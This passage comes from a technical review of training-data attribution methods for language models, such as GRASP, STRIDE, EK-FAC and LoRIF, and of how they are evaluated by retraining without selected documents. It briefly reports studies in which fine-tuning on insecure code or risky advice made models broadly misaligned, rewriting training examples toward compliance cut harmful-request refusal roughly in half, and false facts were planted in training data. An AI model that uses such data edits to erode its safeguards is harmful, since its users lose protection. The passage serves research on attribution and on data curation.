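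GRASP gives each document a relevance score by comparing the model's internal states and prediction errors on the document with those on the benchmark. It then adds terms that depend on how similar the documents in a subset are to one another. GRASP's average correlation with the measured outcomes was 0.361, compared with 0.174 for TracIn, 0.118 for TRAK and 0.051 for BM25.

These figures are not comparable with the GPT-2 ones because Min and colleagues average the loss over all the questions in a benchmark before computing one correlation, which cancels some of the noise in individual questions. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, GRASP's correlation was 0.42 for the whole benchmark but only 0.22 on average for single questions. The lower figure is the relevant one for explaining why a model gave a particular answer.

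GRASP's advantage over the other methods does not seem to depend on a lucky set of runs. Min and colleagues retrained on 30 of the SciQ subsets with three optimizer seeds each, keeping the same predictions. GRASP averaged 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds, and the best competitor averaged 0.24.

In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) used larger models. They pretrained nanochat language models, which have an open design, at four sizes from 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, on 2.7 to 18.2 billion tokens. For each size, they used 500 queries and 256 subsets, each containing 30 per cent of the data.

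For each subset, STRIDE learns a small correction to the model's outputs that improves predictions on documents in the subset and leaves other predictions mostly unchanged. Applying each correction to a query gives a predicted change for that subset. STRIDE then uses sparse regression to look for a small number of documents whose presence or absence explains the predicted changes. None of these steps uses gradients of the trained model.

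| Method | 286M | 537M | 897M | 1.38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (shared words) | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.089 |
| GTE (general text similarity) | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 |
| LoGRA | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 |
| STRIDE without its linearity term | 0.096 | 0.108 | 0.086 | 0.092 |

All of these scores are low. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3 per cent of the variance in the subsets' ranks, compared with about 97 per cent for MAGIC after fine-tuning. GTE, which compares texts without using the trained model, comes close to LoGRA at the three smaller sizes and beats it at the largest. On these models, gradients therefore added little to what text similarity predicted. The noise ceiling may be low too, in which case the scores understate how well the methods work.

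The meaning of the score also depends on how the 256 models were trained. Training them from scratch at all four sizes, each on 30 per cent of the data, would take about $1.8\times10^{22}$ operations. Dagli and colleagues say they ran their experiments on a machine with one H100, which would take about 640 days at the efficiency of the Olmo 3 run. They may have used other hardware or much shorter runs for the retraining. If the subset models started from a model already trained on the full corpus, the score would measure something closer to fine-tuning than to pretraining.

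### What a good score can hide

People usually want attribution to find the few documents that mattered most, but LDS is a poor measure of whether a method does this. Across random subsets, each document contributes to the variance of the outcome in proportion to the square of its effect. Suppose 20 documents each have an effect of 10 on a query, and 100,000 others have effects of 1 or −1 in equal numbers. The top 20 account for only 2 per cent of the variance. A method that scored all the others correctly but gave the top 20 a score of zero would reach a correlation of 0.99, while one that scored the top 20 correctly and gave all the others zero would reach only 0.14.

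*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) provides some evidence that the two abilities go together in practice. The paper compares 28 sets of attribution scores for GPT-2, most of them from methods that compress gradients to save storage. Sets that came closer to reproducing EK-FAC's top 20 documents tended to have a higher LDS, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But EK-FAC itself is one of the 28, and many of the others approximate a similar calculation. The result therefore shows that better approximations do better on both measures, but not that EK-FAC's top 20 are the documents that mattered most.

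For models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, Heo and colleagues test agreement with EK-FAC instead of retraining. EK-FAC's LDS was only 0.257 in Quirke and colleagues' comparison, so a method could agree closely with EK-FAC and still predict the results of retraining poorly.

STRIDE gives more reason for doubt. Its regression assigns a non-zero score to only about 55 documents per query. Dagli and colleagues took one training step on the 10 highest-scoring examples for each query and compared the effect with a step on random examples. Across the four model sizes, the difference in log-probability per token ranged from −0.0125 to 0.0013. They treat negative values as a success, but under their own formula a negative value means that the top examples helped less than random ones. The differences are very small whichever sign is right.

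Another experiment in the same paper shows how a method can predict subset outcomes without tracking what the model learned. Dagli and colleagues fine-tuned models on text that included leaked problems from a mathematics benchmark, then checked whether attribution methods could find the leaked copies. A ready-made version of AirRep, a text encoder whose LDS in pretraining was about the same as LoGRA's, found the copy for 90 per cent of the problems the model had memorised and 94 per cent of those it had not. The encoder was evidently matching the text, since it ranked documents the model had not learned from as highly as the others.

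### Interactions and the size of the subsets

Summing scores ignores interactions between documents, which retraining on random halves reveals. In the earlier case, two documents state the same fact, and the query loss is 1 if the model was trained on either and 5 if it was trained on neither. Each has a leave-one-out effect of 0. But in a random half, the other document is missing half the time, so including one lowers the loss by 2 on average. A method that reported the leave-one-out effects exactly would predict none of the variation between halves. The best additive scores would be 2 for each document, but they would reach a correlation of only $\sqrt{2/3}=0.82$ because the loss is not additive.

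The right score for this pair also depends on the fraction $\alpha$ of the data that each subset keeps. A document in the pair matters only when the other is absent, so its average effect is $4(1-\alpha)$. That is 2.8 when the subsets keep 30 per cent of the data, 2 at 50 per cent and 0.04 at 99 per cent. Only the last is close to the leave-one-out effect. Dagli and colleagues keep 30 per cent, Deng and colleagues keep half, and Ilyas and Engstrom keep between 80 and 99 per cent, so their scores measure different quantities even though all are called LDS.

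Min and colleagues tested several fractions on SciQ. GRASP came first at every fraction except 99 per cent, where it tied with a version without the interaction terms. That version beat BM25 at some fractions but not others.

| Share of data kept | BM25 | GRASP without interactions | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.15 | −0.29 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
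| 90% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 95% | −0.69 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 99% | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The additive version of GRASP performs worse than chance when the subsets keep 20 per cent of the data. The advantage of the interaction terms disappears at 99 per cent, because each subset is missing so little data that interactions hardly matter. The −0.69 for BM25 at 95 per cent is probably noise, since any two such subsets share at least 90 per cent of the pool and should produce nearly identical models. It is still fair to compare methods at the same fraction within one study, but the figures do not apply to other fractions.

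Across the five benchmarks, adding the interaction terms raised GRASP's average correlation from 0.086 to 0.360. This suggests that additivity is a serious limitation in pretraining, but a control experiment by Min and colleagues makes this less certain. They removed the relevance scores and kept only a term for the similarity between documents in the subset. That term does not depend on the benchmark, so it measures a general property of the subset, such as how much its documents repeat one another. It still reached a correlation of 0.246, higher than TracIn or TRAK.

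Some random subsets make better training sets than others, so a method can raise its LDS on every query by predicting which subsets are better, without attributing specific behaviours to specific documents. A simple safeguard would be to report the score of a predictor that ignores the query, so that readers can see how much the method improves on that baseline.

### When the score becomes a target

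The surest way to get a high LDS is to fit the scores directly to retrained models. Park and colleagues describe a method that does this, called datamodels. It trains models on many random subsets, records the query losses, and uses regression to find the document scores that best predict them. They treat it as an oracle because it does very well but may need tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs. Fitting to the target is legitimate here because the scores are tested on other subsets, so they must capture something real about the data to predict the outcomes of new training runs.

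Newer methods build the target in with less compute. STRIDE's training objective includes a term that penalises corrections whose predicted effects are not additive across subsets, and LDS assumes this additivity. Without the term, its LDS falls to between 0.09 and 0.11, below LoGRA at every model size. Dagli and colleagues explain that the regression needs additive effects to work, which is a good reason to include the term, but it constrains only the predicted effects, so the real ones may still not be additive.

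A bigger concern is that the test may reuse the subsets used for fitting. *STRIDE* defines LDS using the same matrix of subsets and documents as the regression. With millions of documents and only a few hundred subsets, a regression can nearly always find a few dozen documents whose pattern of presence and absence fits the predicted changes, whether or not they had any effect. If the test and the regression use the same subsets, LDS shows that the 256 corrections predict the 256 outcomes to some extent, but not that the individual document scores are right. Testing the same document scores on new subsets would settle this.

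GRASP also learns from retraining outcomes, which Min and colleagues use to set the weights of its interaction terms. The correlation on SciQ was 0.42 with weights from SciQ and 0.33 with weights from a logical reasoning benchmark. On the logical reasoning benchmark, the correlation was 0.47 with that benchmark's own weights and 0.30 with the SciQ weights. Part of GRASP's reported advantage may therefore come from tuning, but the versions with transferred weights still beat TracIn and TRAK on both benchmarks.

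Many papers also reuse the same retrained models. Heo and colleagues use subsets and losses released publicly with Kronfluence, a software library for influence functions. The release covers 100 random halves of a GPT-2 fine-tuning set. To let others skip the retraining, Deng and colleagues released 100 models for each of their settings. They use 50 of these models to compute attribution scores and the other 50 for the test. Sharing makes the test practical and comparisons between methods fairer, because every method is tested on the same data rather than on separate sets of runs.

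The drawback is that everyone also shares the same noise. Quirke and colleagues' interval for EK-FAC was ±0.015 with 400 retrained models, so it would be about ±0.03 with 100. If researchers keep the designs that do best on one set of 100 outcomes, some of the apparent improvement will be luck, and this won't show until someone retrains on new subsets.

Scores based on very few subsets are much less reliable. Dagli and colleagues used only five subsets in one fine-tuning experiment on SafeRLHF, a dataset of conversations. TF-IDF, which only counts shared words, scored 0.25 there, compared with 0.03 to 0.07 on three other datasets with 100 subsets each. With five models, one lucky ordering of the models can raise the average over all 500 queries, because the same models tend to do well or badly on many of them.

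## Removing the documents a method ranks highest and retraining

The top-removal test directly checks the few documents that affect a query most, to which LDS gives little weight. An experimenter removes the $k$ documents that a method ranks highest for a query, retrains the model on the rest, and measures how much worse it predicts the query. Removing any $k$ documents changes the model somewhat, so the useful quantity is the difference from a random removal of the same size:

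$$T_k(q)=L\big(q,\theta(D\setminus A_k)\big)-L\big(q,\theta(D\setminus R_k)\big),$$

where $A_k$ contains the method's top $k$ documents and $R_k$ contains $k$ random ones. A positive value means that losing the chosen documents did more damage than losing random ones.

The test needs few runs per query because the effects of the removed documents accumulate. In the earlier example, removing one document raised the query loss by 0.001, differences between paired runs had a standard deviation of 0.01, and detecting the effect took 400 pairs. If the effects of 50 such documents add up, removing them all raises the loss by 0.05, which is five times the standard deviation, so a single pair would usually be enough.

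A method can do well on this test and badly on LDS, or the reverse. In the earlier example, 20 documents each have an effect of 10 on the query, and 100,000 others have effects of 1 or −1. The method that scored only the 20 correctly had an LDS of 0.14, but removing its top 20 documents does 200 units of damage, the most possible. The method that scored only the others correctly had an LDS of 0.99, but removing its top 20 does 20 units of damage.

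The test depends only on which documents are in the top $k$, so the scores don't have to be calibrated, and their sums don't have to be meaningful. Experimenters can therefore apply it to BM25, or to a language model that rates each document from −5 to 5.

The drawback is that every query needs its own retrained models. In *LoRIF*, computing the LDS for 487 queries took 500 training runs of GPT2-small, with five seeds for each of 100 random halves of the data. The removal experiment took about 480 runs for 10 queries, because each combination of query, method and removal size needed separate runs.

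### Controls

A random-removal control is needed partly because deleting data also shortens training. If a model makes a fixed number of passes over its corpus, deleting a quarter of the corpus removes a quarter of the updates. In the *LoRIF* experiment, that meant about 65,000 updates instead of 87,000. Shorter training usually makes a model predict worse, so a comparison with the model trained on all the data mixes this effect with the effect of losing those particular documents. A random removal of equal size shortens training by the same amount. The two removals should contain equal numbers of tokens, because a method that ranks long documents highly would otherwise remove more text than the control.

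Another way to keep the length of training the same is to replace the deleted documents with unrelated ones. The random control should then use the same replacements, in case they affect the model themselves.

A method may beat random removal simply because it finds text on the same subject as the query. Removing the documents BM25 ranks highest tests for this. If that hurts the retrained model as much, the method has found documents that matter, but no better than a word search would have.

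Paired seeds reduce the noise in all these comparisons, but less than when only one document is removed, because deleting thousands of documents from a fixed order changes most of the later batches.

### Removals that did damage

*LoRIF* used all 232,585 blocks of WikiText-103, each 512 tokens long. For each of 10 queries, it removed the blocks that LoRIF or LoGRA ranked either highest or lowest, then retrained GPT2-small with three seeds. It measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The table gives changes in perplexity from the model trained on all the data, with 95 per cent intervals in the last column.

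| Blocks removed | LoRIF's top blocks | Rise per 1,000 extra blocks | LoRIF's bottom blocks | LoRIF minus LoGRA, top blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (0.06%) | +0.87 | 6.8 | −0.07 | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05) |
| 2,325 (1%) | +2.87 | 0.91 | −0.68 | 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.25) |
| 23,258 (10%) | +7.87 | 0.24 | −2.65 | 0.24 (−0.06 to 0.58) |
| 58,146 (25%) | +13.11 | 0.15 | −4.25 | 0.40 (0.02 to 0.86) |

The experiment didn't test removing random blocks, but removing the bottom-ranked blocks partly makes up for this because it shortens training by the same amount. Removing the bottom quarter lowered perplexity by 4.2, while removing the top quarter raised it by 13.1, so shorter training can't explain the difference. The damage per removed block also falls steeply down the ranking, as it should if the most influential blocks come first. The experiment also didn't test removing the blocks that BM25 ranks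 highest, so a word search might have found many of the same blocks.

The experiment separates the two methods much less clearly. When the highest-ranked blocks are removed, the interval excludes zero only once a quarter of the corpus is gone, far more text than anyone would call the source of a model's answer. Removing the lowest-ranked blocks separates the methods from 1 per cent upwards, with LoRIF slightly ahead. The two methods do similar calculations and probably choose many of the same blocks, so large differences were unlikely. Ten queries is also a small sample.

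*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* includes BM25 as a baseline. Its method, DABGO, makes two copies of the model, trains one to predict the query better and the other to predict it worse, and ranks training passages by how much their loss differs between the two. The researchers trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on about two million tokens of Project Gutenberg books. For four generated passages, they removed the top 20, 50 or 100 training blocks, between 0.1 and 0.6 per cent of the data, and retrained. Removing the blocks ranked highest by DABGO consistently led to a higher loss than removing those ranked highest by BM25, TrackStar or Gecko, which compares texts by their embeddings.

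This result is encouraging, but the experiment used only four queries, so a few unusual training runs could change the order of the methods. It also didn't include random removal as a comparison. Two design choices made the test harder to pass. DABGO ignores the direction of each effect, so its top blocks may include some that had made the query harder to predict. The training blocks also overlap by half, so removing one leaves nearly all of its text in other blocks.

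Quirke and colleagues removed individual tokens instead of documents. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on specialist text and used MAGIC to score each token's effect on a benchmark on the same subject. Retraining without the top 10 per cent of tokens raised the benchmark loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10 per cent. The difference of 0.059 is a better measure than the ratio of 21, because the increase from random removal is so small that a little seed noise could double or halve the ratio. A filter that removed the subject's technical terms would be the equivalent of a BM25 control here, and it might also raise the loss considerably.

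Removal has also worked on unwanted behaviour caused by fine-tuning on narrow datasets. *Concept Influence* reports experiments with Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on four datasets, such as bad medical advice and insecure code, that make a model behave badly in general. To test whether they could shift the behaviour in both directions, researchers removed either the examples a method ranked as most responsible for it or those ranked as least responsible. The paper's own method did best on all four datasets.

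### What the damage leaves open

If removing the top-ranked documents does much more damage than removing the controls, those documents mattered as a group. This evidence is causal and doesn't depend on the assumptions behind the scores. It applies only to that training recipe and the rest of that corpus, since the same documents might have mattered less if other text had contained similar information.

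The test does not reveal influential documents that the method missed. In the example with 20 important documents, suppose a method found 10 of them and filled the other 10 places with documents of effect 1. Removing its selection would do 110 units of damage, which would look excellent beside a random removal that did almost none. Experimenters would not know that 200 was possible, because finding the most damaging set would mean retraining on far too many subsets. LDS has a noise ceiling that experimenters can estimate, but the top-removal test has no comparable ceiling they can estimate.

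Removing the top-ranked documents together also doesn't show how much each one contributed. Five of 50 removed documents may account for the entire effect, and the result would be the same whether the method had ranked those five first or last among the 50. Removing the top 25 and the next 25 in separate runs would narrow this down. Splitting the groups further, down to single documents, would amount to leave-one-out retraining, which is noisy.

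### Why a null result is ambiguous

When removal does little damage, the method may have chosen the wrong documents, or it may have chosen the right ones from a corpus with plenty of others like them. Suppose that $n$ pages state a fact and the query loss is

$$L(n)=1+4e^{-n/20}.$$

With 1,000 such pages, a perfect method could identify 900 of them, and removing those 900 would raise the loss by only 0.027. Removing another 80 would raise it by a further 1.44. An experimenter who stopped at 900 might conclude that the method had failed.

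In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples, a 1 per cent sample of its public instruction data. They tried to remove seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with several methods, removed the top 10 or 25 per cent and retrained. On most behaviours, no method clearly beat random removal. Only about 0.2 per cent of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10 per cent of the data did not make the model say it less.

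To check that their methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. Fine-tuning on the mixture made the model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7 per cent of the time. Removing 6,000 random examples reduced this rate to 13.9 per cent. The rate fell to zero when a language model chose which examples to remove, to 2.7 per cent when a probe (a simple classifier of the model's internal states) chose them, and only to 12.2 per cent when EK-FAC chose them. With 800 answers per model, sampling error could account for the difference between EK-FAC and random removal.

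EK-FAC also did poorly where removal was known to work, so its failure on the broad behaviours is weak evidence about them. The failures of the probe and the language model are more informative because both had passed the easier test. Their failures suggest that the broad behaviours didn't depend on any small set of examples.

Results from training on narrow slices of the data support this explanation. Models fine-tuned only on coding problems also leaned liberal and presented both sides, although some other behaviours were weaker. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned many of these habits before fine-tuning and that almost any conversation data would bring them out. In that case, they were removing documents from the wrong stage of training. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier checkpoint.

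Refusing harmful requests was the exception. It did not increase after training on coding alone, decreased when the highest-ranked examples were removed, and returned when such examples were added to the coding data. Adding documents back is useful alongside removal because it shows whether those documents are enough to produce a behaviour, even if others could also produce it.

Redundancy is less of a problem when experimenters control how many documents contain a fact. *DATE-LM* (2025) plants false facts in the training data, for instance that an Italian cheese comes from Canada. Removing the 10 highest-ranked examples for each subject and retraining reduced false answers, and attribution methods did better than the baselines. Benchmarks such as FTRACE-TREx, which pair facts with passages that state them, allow similar removals.

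### Rewriting the examples instead of deleting them

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, asked whether examples with high influence scores can matter even when deleting them has little effect. They fine-tuned four models with one to seven billion parameters and used EK-FAC to rank the training examples by their effect on abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They selected the 2.5 per cent of examples with the highest scores and the 2.5 per cent with the lowest. In separate runs, they deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and rewrote the responses. They made the same changes to random examples and kept the data order fixed.

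Deletion and upweighting had small, unstable effects, sometimes in the opposite direction to the prediction. Trying other weights did not produce a consistent pattern. Rewriting worked much better. Luo and colleagues replaced the chosen responses with abstentions, and the table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model then abstained.

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
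|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35 | 39 | 43 | 49 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 48 | 48 | 56 | 63 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42 | 47 | 63 | 49 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47 | 50 | 60 | 63 |

They found the same contrast in refusal of harmful requests. OLMo 2 7B scored 0.84 on the HarmBench benchmark before any change, 0.83 after they deleted the examples that supposedly helped it refuse, and 0.81 after they deleted random ones, so the predicted damage did not appear. Rewriting the supposedly helpful examples to encourage compliance lowered the score to 0.42, compared with 0.63 for rewriting random examples.

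Scores that fail a deletion test can therefore still be informative. They can identify places in the training data where a different response would have changed the model, even if the original response made little difference. This is useful for editing a dataset. But an attribution is a claim that the original document contributed to the behaviour, and successful rewriting doesn't support that claim, because the new response is new training data with its own effects.

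The table also gives reason to doubt that the scores captured the direction of influence. Low-scoring examples supposedly discouraged abstention and high-scoring ones encouraged it, yet rewriting either kind increased abstention. In three of the four models, rewriting the low-scoring examples worked better. Both ends of the ranking contained many prompts about unanswerable questions, so the method may mainly have picked out prompts on the right subject. Luo and colleagues compared EK-FAC with TRAK, several simpler gradient measures and a probe, and EK-FAC had the strongest lasting effect. They did not include BM25 or another measure of text similarity, which would have been the most direct check on this explanation.

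### Removals during pretraining

Few published experiments remove documents from a full pretraining run, even for models with open recipes. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) cites one in which Kandpal and colleagues (2023) removed every document where the key terms of certain factual questions appeared together, then trained a new model from scratch. These documents made up 30 per cent of the corpus and were selected by matching terms, not by attribution scores. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) does use influence scores on models trained from scratch, and intervenes on the top-ranked samples at particular training steps. Its models are the four smallest in the open Pythia suite, with 14 million to 160 million parameters.

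Nadkarni and colleagues used less compute by repeating only part of the training. They started from early checkpoints of OLMo 2, whose data order is public, and reran 500 steps of the 1B model or 150 steps of the 7B model with some documents replaced. The replacements came from the next part of the corpus, so the number of steps stayed the same. They chose which documents to replace by matching terms, by BM25, or by DPR, which compares embeddings of the question and the text.

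For questions that the model had just learned to answer, they replaced the 1,000 highest-ranked documents per question. On science questions from SciQ, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 81 per cent to 51 per cent with BM25 and 55 per cent with DPR. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 25 per cent. The effect varied widely. The 1B model's accuracy on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU fell less, from 90 per cent to 76 per cent with BM25 and 86 per cent with DPR. Replacing 2,000 documents per question barely changed the results.

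Removing the documents BM25 ranked highest did more damage than removing DPR's in every comparison, so BM25 is evidently a demanding control. But much of the knowledge survived, and a separate experiment on simple facts suggests why. Replacing every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer left accuracy at least 30 percentage points above the baseline. Replacing every document that mentioned either one stopped the model from learning the facts, but required changing 17 to 44 per cent of the data. Accuracy on other facts barely changed, so the model had not just become worse overall.

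These experiments cover only 150 steps near the start of training. A fact the model fails to learn then may reappear many times later, so the effect on the finished model could be much smaller. Nadkarni and colleagues also got different results when they repeated the same steps on the same data, which they attribute to splitting the work across processors. Fixing the seed and data order does not remove all the randomness at this scale, so they averaged three to five runs per condition.

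A full-run version would be expensive but conceivable. Testing one method on Olmo 3 7B for a single query, with BM25 and random removal as controls and three seeds per condition, would take nine runs and cost about 3.9 million dollars. Ten queries would take 63 runs and cost about 27 million dollars, because they could all share the same three random-removal runs.

Testing unrelated queries together would cost much less. An experimenter could split 100 queries into two groups, then train one model without the top documents for the first group and another without those for the second. Each model would serve as the control for the other group, provided both removals took out the same amount of text. With three seeds, this would take six runs and cost about $2.6 million, or twice that with BM25 removals included. Unlearning the documents from the finished model would cost even less, but it would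 measure their effect on a model that had already learned from them.

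## Removing a known kind of text and asking whether attribution finds it

In the top-removal test, the attribution method selects which documents to remove, so the result does not reveal influential documents that the method missed. Researchers can instead choose a kind of text, such as every sentence with a certain grammatical construction, and train one model with it and another without it. If only the first model has the corresponding ability, the model needed that text to learn it. The researchers then use an attribution method to rank training sentences by their influence on the ability, and count how many of the top-ranked sentences are of the kind they removed.

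Sindlinger and colleagues did this with GPT-2-type models that they trained from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Models trained on up to 1.3 billion tokens had 125 million parameters, and those trained on more had 356 million. They removed text that supported four grammatical phenomena and several hundred facts.

### How the test works

Each grammar query is a pair of sentences with one small difference, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Let $s^+$ be the correct version and $s^-$ an incorrect one. Sindlinger and colleagues count a query as attributable to the removed text if

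$$\log p_{\text{full}}(s^+)>\log p_{\text{full}}(s^-)\ \text{ for every } s^-,\qquad \log p_{\text{filtered}}(s^+)\le\log p_{\text{filtered}}(s^-)\ \text{ for some } s^-.$$

The model trained on everything prefers the correct version, and the model trained on the filtered corpus does not. A grammar query has one incorrect version, while a fact has one for each wrong answer. For a fact, the full model must rank the right answer first in three different wordings.

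For attributable queries, they rank the training sentences by the difference between two influence scores:

$$\Delta I(z)=I(z,s^+)-I(z,s^-).$$

A sentence about boys or injuries may influence both versions of the example above. The subtraction cancels most of that shared influence, so the remainder should mainly concern the choice between "himself" and "herself".

The researchers tested TrackStar, GradSim (which compares gradients without correcting for curvature) and K-FAC (EK-FAC without its final correction), with BM25 as the baseline. To save compute, each method ranked a sample of five million sentences. For grammar, the sample had the same share of target sentences as the whole corpus. For facts, the researchers added each fact's target sentences to one fixed sample. They measured precision at 10, the percentage of the ten highest-ranked sentences that were target sentences.

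### Whether the models needed the removed text

The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model preferred the correct sentence, before and after filtering. Guessing would score 50.

| Phenomenon and example pair | 68M tokens | 130M | 1.3B | 5.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives: the boy hurt himself / herself | 58.1 → 61.7 | 59.6 → 56.9 | 74.7 → 30.5 | 75.0 → 49.9 |
| Negative polarity: I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 34.0 → 18.0 | 41.0 → 26.0 | 73.0 → 46.0 | 86.0 → 54.0 |
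| Quantifiers: there are few cars / all cars | 91.7 → 68.5 | 97.1 → 87.5 | 98.1 → 93.4 | 98.1 → 91.3 |
| Question word order: which girls ran / which ran girls | 21.8 → 12.6 | 22.0 → 19.5 | 39.3 → 27.8 | 58.7 → 44.5 |

With 5.6 billion tokens, filtering brought accuracy on three of the four phenomena close to chance or below it, which is good evidence that the model had needed the removed text to learn them. The model kept most of its ability on the quantifier pattern. The smallest model did slightly better on reflexives after filtering, so it had no overall ability on them that could be traced to the removed sentences.

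The evidence is weaker for individual queries because there was only one pair of models per condition. The two models shared their starting parameters but not their data order, so some answers would have differed even without filtering. At 5.6 billion tokens, 354 reflexive answers were correct before filtering and wrong after it, while 103 went from wrong to correct. Chance should cause about as many changes in each direction, so perhaps 100 of the 354 had nothing to do with the removed text. A second model trained on the unfiltered data with a different seed would give a better estimate.

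Facts were much harder to remove. Sindlinger and colleagues used BEAR, a benchmark of 7,731 facts with about 32 candidate answers each, and kept only the facts whose two names (such as Paris and France) appear together in at least ten training sentences. For each fact the full model knew, they deleted every sentence that contained both names. They also deleted sentences with only one of the names, unless that name appeared in at least 30,000 sentences.

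The model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia knew 659 of the 3,221 eligible facts, and the filtered model still knew 398 of those. That left 261 attributable facts. The filtered model also gained 158 facts that the full model had got wrong, so chance might account for more than half of the losses. (Some of the gains may have a real cause. For instance, deleting sentences about Warsaw makes it a less tempting wrong answer to questions about other capitals.)

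### How much of the removed text the methods found

These are the precision-at-10 results for the grammar queries at 5.6 billion tokens, in per cent:

| Phenomenon | Attributable queries | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Negative polarity | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Quantifiers | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Question word order | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

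TrackStar did best on facts, slightly ahead of K-FAC. Even so, precision reached only 35 per cent for the model trained on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and 26 per cent for the Wikipedia model. K-FAC was the most consistent method overall. In a smaller comparison, adding the EK-FAC correction raised average precision on the grammar queries only from 55.9 to 56.1 per cent.

BM25 scored 100 per cent on reflexives. It roughly matched K-FAC on question word order and scored below the best attribution method on everything else. The perfect score follows from how the researchers built the test. They removed every training sentence containing a reflexive word, and the two sentences in each test pair differ only in that word. Subtracting BM25's score for one from its score for the other means that only training sentences containing a reflexive can score above zero, and all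 of those are targets. In the negative polarity example, the pair differs in the word "not", so the same subtraction favours sentences with "not" even if they lack a word like "anymore".

Sindlinger and colleagues also found that K-FAC's precision was nearly always higher on attributable queries than on queries the model had not learned, as it should be if the scores reflect learning. But the gap was small for reflexives and question word order, so much of the recovery in those cases may come from resemblance between the texts.

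The subtraction also makes the test easier than ordinary attribution, because someone investigating a model's answer usually has no matching incorrect version that differs in exactly the relevant way. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked about as well for quantifiers, question word order and facts, but its precision was substantially lower for reflexives and negative polarity.

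The amount of training data only modestly affected recovery, except on reflexives, where precision was much higher for the models trained on less text. That higher precision is not clearly a success for attribution, because removing the reflexive sentences did not lower the smallest model's accuracy.

### Whether the other high-ranking sentences were mistakes

Most of the non-target sentences that K-FAC ranked highly for the grammar queries shared a relevant feature with the target. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" also links a pronoun to the subject. For negative polarity, some sentences contained a negation but no word like "anymore", and others the reverse.

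The target sentences that K-FAC did find usually contained the same key word as the query. At 5.6 billion tokens, this was true of 96 per cent of the reflexive hits and 79 per cent of the negative polarity hits. Influence scores therefore seem to depend heavily on particular words, even when the query is meant to test a general rule.

For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19 per cent mentioned both. About 22 per cent were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues think this happens because they rescaled all gradients to the same length, which gives a name more weight in a very short text. The reported precision also understates how much removed text the methods found, because only sentences with both names count as hits, although the filter had removed many sentences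 with one.

Sindlinger and colleagues did not remove these related sentences and retrain, so their experiment cannot show whether the sentences influenced the model or attribution picked them out by mistake. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran that test on 15 grammatical phenomena in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and ranked the sentences by influence using EK-FAC. For each phenomenon, they set aside direct evidence, the sentences that a filter identified as examples of it. They then removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus, and retrained.

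Accuracy fell further than after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for all 15 phenomena and all five models. The average extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy less, as did removing 60,000 random examples of the construction itself, which was possible only for the five phenomena with enough examples.

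Removing the indirect evidence for one phenomenon also mostly affected that phenomenon, lowering accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points and on the others by only 0.3. Many of the indirect evidence sentences shared part of the relevant structure. For 11 phenomena where Dai and colleagues could measure this, the indirect evidence met the filter's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences.

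A correct attribution method can therefore have a recovery rate well below 100 per cent. Direct evidence made up a median of 5.7 per cent of the 60,000 most influential sentences in the full ranking, and the rest included sentences that the models needed. Precision at 10 counts these sentences as errors, so it is more useful for comparing methods on the same queries than for measuring how often a method is right.

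The researchers did not check the indirect evidence by hand, so some direct examples may have remained after filtering. Accuracy also tended to fall more on phenomena that the models had learned poorly before any removal. On one of these, a type of question, they had been right only 31 per cent of the time. All the test sentences came from templates with a limited vocabulary, so some of the drop may reflect the templates more than the grammar.

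### Learning from the text that remains

Linguists had already used filtered training data to test what models can learn without direct examples. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which a singular article precedes a plural noun. They trained models on a corpus of 100 million words, with and without the 2,448 examples they had detected. To keep the amount of training equal, they replaced the deleted sentences with repeats of others.

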